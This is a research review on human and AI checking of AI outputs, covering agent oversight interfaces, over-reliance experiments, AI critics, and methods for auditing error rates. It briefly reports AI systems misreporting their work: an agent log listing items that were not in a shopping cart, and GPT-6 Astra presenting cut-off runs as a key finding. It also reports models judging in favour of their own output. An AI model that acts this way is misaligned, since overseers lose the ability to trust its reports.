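In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype plan mode with 24 spreadsheet users. Microsoft has since added a plan mode to Excel Copilot. Before making a plan, the agent asked about anything unclear, such as what period a budget should cover. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions. They stated 14% of their requirements after the agent had started editing the spreadsheet, compared with 41% when they worked without a plan. The questions therefore seem to help people work out what they want early, which could prevent some wrong requests.

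It was less clear whether the plan improved the finished spreadsheets, because they were much the same with and without one. Fourteen participants praised the option to edit the plan directly, but only two used it.

A second AI system can review the code once it is written. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) collected 54,713 review comments that three AI agents had made on 341 software projects, so this practice is already common. But AI reviewers don't fully replace a second person. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 95% of AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements. Human reviewers also discussed testing, asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge with their colleagues.

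### Agents' actions

An agent that uses a web browser can buy the wrong ticket or delete a file, and checking its final report may come too late to prevent the mistake. Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI therefore lets people intervene at several points (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Users can edit the plan, take over the browser while the agent is working, and approve or refuse actions that are hard to undo. They can also read a record of every step, with screenshots.

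The agent's log can be long, and it is sometimes wrong. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza, then added two side dishes. The log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Comparing the log with the cart would have revealed the mistake, for the same reason that a legal database was a better check than asking ChatGPT again.

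Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. It helped people find errors faster, though not noticeably more accurately.

Approving every step would take up most of the time an agent saves. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends stricter checks for actions that could do more harm. An agent could browse websites freely if it keeps a log, but it would normally need approval before transferring money or deleting data. It should also prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. If the hospital's triage system could reserve beds, it might search for free beds without asking but need a nurse's approval before giving away a bed that another patient was waiting for.

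## How well people check AI outputs, and what the checks add to an audit

A checking tool is useful only if the people using it reject wrong outputs and accept right ones. Researchers measure this by mixing mistakes into a set of AI outputs and recording how people respond. Over-reliance is accepting an output that the person should have rejected or corrected. Under-reliance is rejecting a good output, or checking it for so long that the AI saves no time.

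### Coloured numbers in a search tool

In an early experiment, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*) asked 90 people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four routine pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long (1.6 minutes per pair instead of 3.4).

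The fifth pair included a Toyota for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the people with the search engine, 93% still chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. That 47% had worded their questions differently and received a correct answer, so they hadn't caught a mistake either. The other 27 people all received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. None of them asked again, although the figure was implausibly small for such a large vehicle.

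In a second experiment, with 120 people, the tool coloured its numbers. Red marked numbers to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and green marked the rest. On the pair where the model tended to fail, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green. People who saw colours took longer on that pair because they asked more questions, although Gordon and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that highlighting helps users spot wrong information faster.

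The clearest result comes from people who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison at once:

| | Asked again on a pair the tool usually got right | Asked again on the pair it usually got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No colours | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Colours | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Without colours, people were equally unlikely to double-check right and wrong answers, so they apparently couldn't tell them apart. Colours helped a lot, but about half the people still didn't ask a useful second question.

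The researchers arranged for the wrong numbers to appear mostly in red, so the experiment can't show what happens when the colours are wrong. As a rough estimate, if only 30% of wrong numbers turned red and people treated the rest like uncoloured ones, they would double-check about 22% of wrong answers (0.3 × 48% + 0.7 × 11%), down from 48%. They could easily check wrong numbers shown in green even less often than uncoloured ones. Colours based on a model's probabilities can be wrong because those probabilities don't reliably track whether the model is right. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that training on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse.

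### Doubting an answer and checking it

The models in those experiments are long out of date, and people now know much more about AI's mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time, for example against other websites.

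These are reports of what people think they do. Someone who looks up one answer in twenty can truthfully say that she checks sometimes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares earlier experiments, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as three separate outcomes. For example, a doctor might be sceptical of AI-written letters but still sign every one without checking it against the patient's chart.

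Warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" mostly affect scepticism, which is already common. The survey's respondents disliked these general warnings and responded better to advice to check results and give feedback. Following that advice takes time, however, and Kelley and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which office workers said lack of time was one thing that kept them from thinking critically about AI output.

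### What experts catch and what they miss

Even experts miss many errors in AI outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates videos of teaching. Its developers planted errors in some of the ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which were the largest.

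Like the spreadsheet users whom Ferdowsi and colleagues tested, the experts were much better at confirming right outputs than at catching wrong ones.

To see what such rates would mean in practice, take the hospital from the previous section, where 4% of AI-drafted letters contain a serious mistake. If doctors there checked as well as the *EduPanel* experts, 1,000 letters would turn out like this:

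| | Doctor objects | Doctor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with a serious mistake | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Correct letters | 96 | 864 | 960 |

The careful doctors would be right on 88% of the letters, while a doctor who signed everything unread would be right on 96%. But the careful doctors would catch 18 serious mistakes, and the doctor who signed everything would catch none. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge checkers, for the same reason it was a bad way to judge the triage tool.

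The 96 false alarms also create work for staff. Only about one objection in six is justified, and if each one leads to a phone call or a rewritten letter, staff may start to treat objections as a nuisance. If a false alarm means only a second look at the chart, the hospital can easily handle the extra work.

The *EduPanel* experts also rarely changed their ratings after seeing the system's. This protected them from some of its errors but probably limited how much they gained from its correct ratings. It also means that final decisions are a poor record of checking, because an auditor who saw only the experts' final ratings couldn't tell which errors they had noticed.

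### Showing the source or explaining the answer

What people see next to an answer affects whether they notice that it is wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this at Australia's national science agency. Participants checked details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, including where a study had taken place and what it had found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta.

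One group received the full article. A second received the three paragraphs that an ordinary search algorithm picked as the best match for the answer. A third received a language model's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as people with the full article. People with explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer of its errors, but were also confident in their judgements. Some preliminary evidence suggested that explanations did more harm when the answers were complex, and the full article may be the safest option for those answers.

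This is a fairly strong argument for showing people the source, but a weaker one against explanations in general. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, so when an answer was wrong, the model often argued for something false, though it sometimes explained the error instead. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped.

The researchers had to invent the wrong answers, because all 15 of the model's original answers were correct. People who find a mistake in every third answer have good reason to stay alert, but they may be less alert at work after approving 200 correct letters. They could well catch fewer mistakes there than in the experiment, and nearly all such experiments have this problem.

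### Checking fatigue

Long stretches of checking may make this worse. Gordon and colleagues expected that people with too many outputs to verify would use checking tools less, but they offered this as a hypothesis to test. Short experiments can't settle it because they involve too little checking. The car shoppers made only three or five decisions, most of them in a few minutes each, which is much less work than checking discharge letters for a full day.

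A hospital could measure fatigue itself by planting mistakes in the letters that doctors check at the start and end of a shift, then removing them before the letters go out. The hospital would need to plant many mistakes. If doctors caught 60% of 50 early mistakes and about 45% of 50 late ones, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. With 200 mistakes at each end of the shift, the margin would fall to about 10 points.

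### When an AI critic helps

An AI critic is a model that reviews an output and points out possible mistakes. It can read every letter at any hour, so it could make up for some human weaknesses.

How well a critic works depends partly on its instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on scientific manuscripts that contained 145 verified errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when asked to verify the content. With the ordinary request, neither model found any error that reversed a trend, and both found fewer errors when given the figures along with the text. Both models are much weaker than today's best, so these rates are probably far too low for a current critic. Instructions may still matter for stronger models, since a model can write a fluent review without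 checking anything.

Suppose the hospital's critic catches 60% of serious mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of correct letters. Out of 1,000 letters, it flags 24 of the 40 with serious mistakes and 48 of the 960 correct ones. Reading those 72 letters takes staff six hours at five minutes each. If they recognise every real mistake among them, they catch 24. Staff who caught 60% of mistakes on their own would also catch 24 by reading all 1,000 letters, but it would take them 83 hours.

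The saving is large, but the other 16 mistakes go out in letters that nobody has read. False alarms also become a bigger problem as the system improves. If only four letters in 1,000 contained a serious mistake, the same critic would flag about 52 letters, and only two or three of those would contain one, so staff would read about 20 flagged letters for each real mistake.

The hospital could instead have staff read everything and use the critic as well. The benefit depends on whether the critic catches mistakes that staff miss. Out of 100 serious mistakes, staff miss 40, and the critic alone would also catch 60%. If the critic's errors are unrelated to theirs, it catches 24 of the 40 they miss, bringing the combined total to 84. If both tend to miss the same subtle mistakes, the critic might catch only eight of the 40, for a combined total of 68. A critic's overall catch rate is therefore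 not enough to predict how much it adds.

### Why shared errors matter

An AI critic is most likely to share a model's errors when it is the same model. It may also be biased towards its own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased, and that greater capability could even make the bias worse. A company that let a biased model choose between its own draft and an employee's could therefore end up with the worse draft.

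Even the best current models still make mistakes for a critic to catch. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

An earlier round of the Epoch tests shows how a shared assumption can hide an error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. The experiment gave those models too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A critic that read only the write-up might find nothing wrong, because the conclusion fits the numbers. A person who opened a few of the failed runs could have seen that they had been cut off.

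The evidence a critic receives may therefore matter more than which model serves as the critic. A critic for the hospital's letters should receive the patient's chart, and preferably not the first model's account of how it wrote the letter. Using a different company's model as the critic should also help, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. To measure what a critic adds, the hospital could give only some staff the critic, plant the same mistakes in both groups' letters, and count the mistakes each group catches and the false alarms it raises.

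Some outputs need less checking. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Turning single checks into audit evidence

Doctors at the hospital may correct hundreds of letters a year, but an auditor can't work out the system's error rate from their corrections. They look harder at letters that seem odd, they disagree about what counts as a mistake, and they seldom record the letters they accept. To get usable evidence, the auditor has to organise the checks differently:

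1. Draw a random sample from all the letters that one version of the system wrote in a stated period.
2. Define an error before anyone starts. A serious mistake might be any medicine or dose that is missing, added or wrong compared with the chart.
3. Record every verdict, including acceptances, with the checker's name, the time spent and the documents consulted.
4. Have a second person check some of the letters without seeing the first verdict, and have a third settle disagreements.
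5. Estimate how many mistakes the checkers missed.

The last step is easy to forget and can change the audit's result. The following calculations are illustrations and don't come from a study.

Suppose the checkers examine 300 random letters and find no serious mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If 1% of all letters contained a serious mistake, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%, provided the checkers catch every serious mistake.

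If they catch only a share *s* of the mistakes, and the true rate is *p*, each letter has a chance *sp* of containing a mistake that somebody notices. The chance of finding none in *n* letters is (1 − *sp*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *s*

For 300 clean letters, the bound depends on the catch rate like this:

| Share of mistakes the checkers catch | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad letters a day, out of 200 |
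|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 3.3 |
| 44% (all planted errors in *EduPanel*) | 2.3% | 4.5 |
| 29% (its two-point errors) | 3.4% | 6.9 |

If the audit criterion is "serious mistakes in no more than 2% of letters", the same clean sample is enough to pass at a catch rate of 60%, but not at 44%. The hospital can compensate for missed mistakes by checking more letters. At a 60% catch rate, it would need about 500 clean letters to bring the bound back to 1%, which would take roughly 42 hours instead of 25.

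A sample of 300 also gives little information about small groups of patients. If 30 of the letters concern patients who need an interpreter, and the checkers find no errors in those 30, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is about 10% if the checkers are perfect and 16% if they catch 60% of errors.

An auditor should be suspicious if the log contains too few objections. Checkers who wrongly object to 10% of correct letters, as the *EduPanel* experts did with ratings, would raise about 30 objections in 300 correct letters, and a second person would then dismiss them. If the log contains no objections at all, the checkers probably weren't reading very carefully.

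### Estimating the mistakes that checkers miss

The auditor can estimate the catch rate by planting mistakes. If checkers catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. At 46%, the bound from 300 clean letters would be 2.2%, so the hospital would no longer have shown that it meets the 2% criterion.

The estimate also depends on which mistakes the auditor plants. The *EduPanel* experts caught four-point errors almost twice as often as two-point ones. An auditor who planted only obvious mistakes, such as a letter with the wrong patient's name, would overestimate how many subtle ones the checkers catch. It is better to model planted mistakes on real ones from earlier letters, although these include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

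Two independent checks of the same letters provide another estimate. Suppose the first checker finds 12 mistakes, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first checker found six of the second's ten, which suggests that she catches about 60% of all mistakes. Her 12 would then be 60% of a total of 20. The two checkers found 16 different mistakes between them, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times.

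This method assumes that the two checkers miss different things. If the letters contained ten more mistakes that neither checker could recognise, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, although the true total would be 30. For example, if the chart still lists a medicine that the patient stopped taking a year ago, a letter may repeat the mistake, and everyone who compares the letter with the chart will approve it.

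### Searching for failures with a language model

Random samples are also bad at finding rare failures. If one letter in 2,000 confuses two medicines with similar names, a sample of 300 letters has only about a 14% chance of including that error, so someone has to search for it specifically.

Rastogi and colleagues designed AdaTest++ for this kind of search in 2023. With it, a person and a language model look for failures in a system together. A doctor might suspect the confusion between similar names and describe it. The language model could then write dozens of invented patient records containing such pairs, and the doctor would judge the resulting letters and use the failures to decide what to try next. Gordon and colleagues write that Rastogi's team reported success in auditing language models with language models and stressed "sensemaking", which roughly means working out what separate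 failures have in common.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because the model can produce more test cases in a minute than a doctor could in a day, while the doctor knows which confusions would be dangerous. But the search can miss failures that the doctor doesn't anticipate and the model's test cases don't cover. It also can't provide an error rate, because the cases are chosen to be difficult. If 40 of 200 tests fail, that doesn't mean 20% of ordinary letters are wrong. An audit needs the search to find out how severe failures can be, but it also needs a random sample to estimate the error rate.

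### Involving users in the audit

In user-engaged auditing, the people who use a system, or live with its results, help to find its problems. The main idea is that they may know things experts don't, as a patient knows that she stopped taking her medicine. Some users have done this uninvited, and have exposed harmful behaviour in search engines, rating sites and translation software that experts had missed. Companies have also organised this kind of auditing. In 2021, for example, Twitter ran a "bias bounty" in which outsiders looked for bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

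For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Guo and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies and worked with them on designs for user audits. All 12 had tried to involve users in testing, both to understand how people experienced a system's problems and to make up for their own teams' blind spots. They also wanted evidence to help them argue for fairness work to their own management.

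The practitioners struggled to recruit and motivate people with the relevant background, and to give them useful guidance. Users with no instructions may not know where to start, but if a company tells them what to look for, they tend to repeat its own team's search.

Combining users' reports was difficult too. Suppose 100 patients read their letters, and the six who speak little English can't follow the instructions for taking their medicines. If the auditor goes by majority vote, the letters count as clear. Deng and colleagues warn that relying on the majority can hide the biases an audit is supposed to find. The auditor could avoid this by reporting results for each group and following up any serious complaint, even if only one person makes it. A single complaint can prove that a problem exists but can't show how common it is.

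Practitioners said companies also had reasons to avoid finding out, including bad publicity, legal and privacy concerns, and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. Similar reasons kept some New York employers from publishing their bias audits. The study is small and covers only people who had already tried the method, so companies that never considered it may face other obstacles.

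Later methods involve users in different ways. In Kim and colleagues' assurance framework, auditors interview end-users about the whole system. In Park and colleagues' workflow, AI agents suggest test prompts. These could give users a place to start, but could also steer them towards problems the agents can already detect.

### Questions that outputs can't answer

By checking outputs, people can show that a system makes a particular kind of mistake and roughly how often. Auditors need other evidence to answer their other questions, no matter how many outputs people check.

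Checking a model's outputs doesn't show where its training data came from. A model could write 300 perfect letters after training on patient records that the vendor had no right to use. To find that out, an auditor has to read contracts and consent forms and trace the records to their source. Checking the letters also doesn't show who can switch the system off, or whether anyone has tested restoring an earlier version.

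Staff who check only the patients the triage tool flags won't find the urgent cases it misses. Likewise, every summary a hiring tool writes might be accurate even if the tool selects women at half the rate it selects men.

Finally, a correct output doesn't show that anybody needed it. Even if the document-tagging tool in Kim and colleagues' first pilot tagged every document correctly, its intended users had not asked for it.
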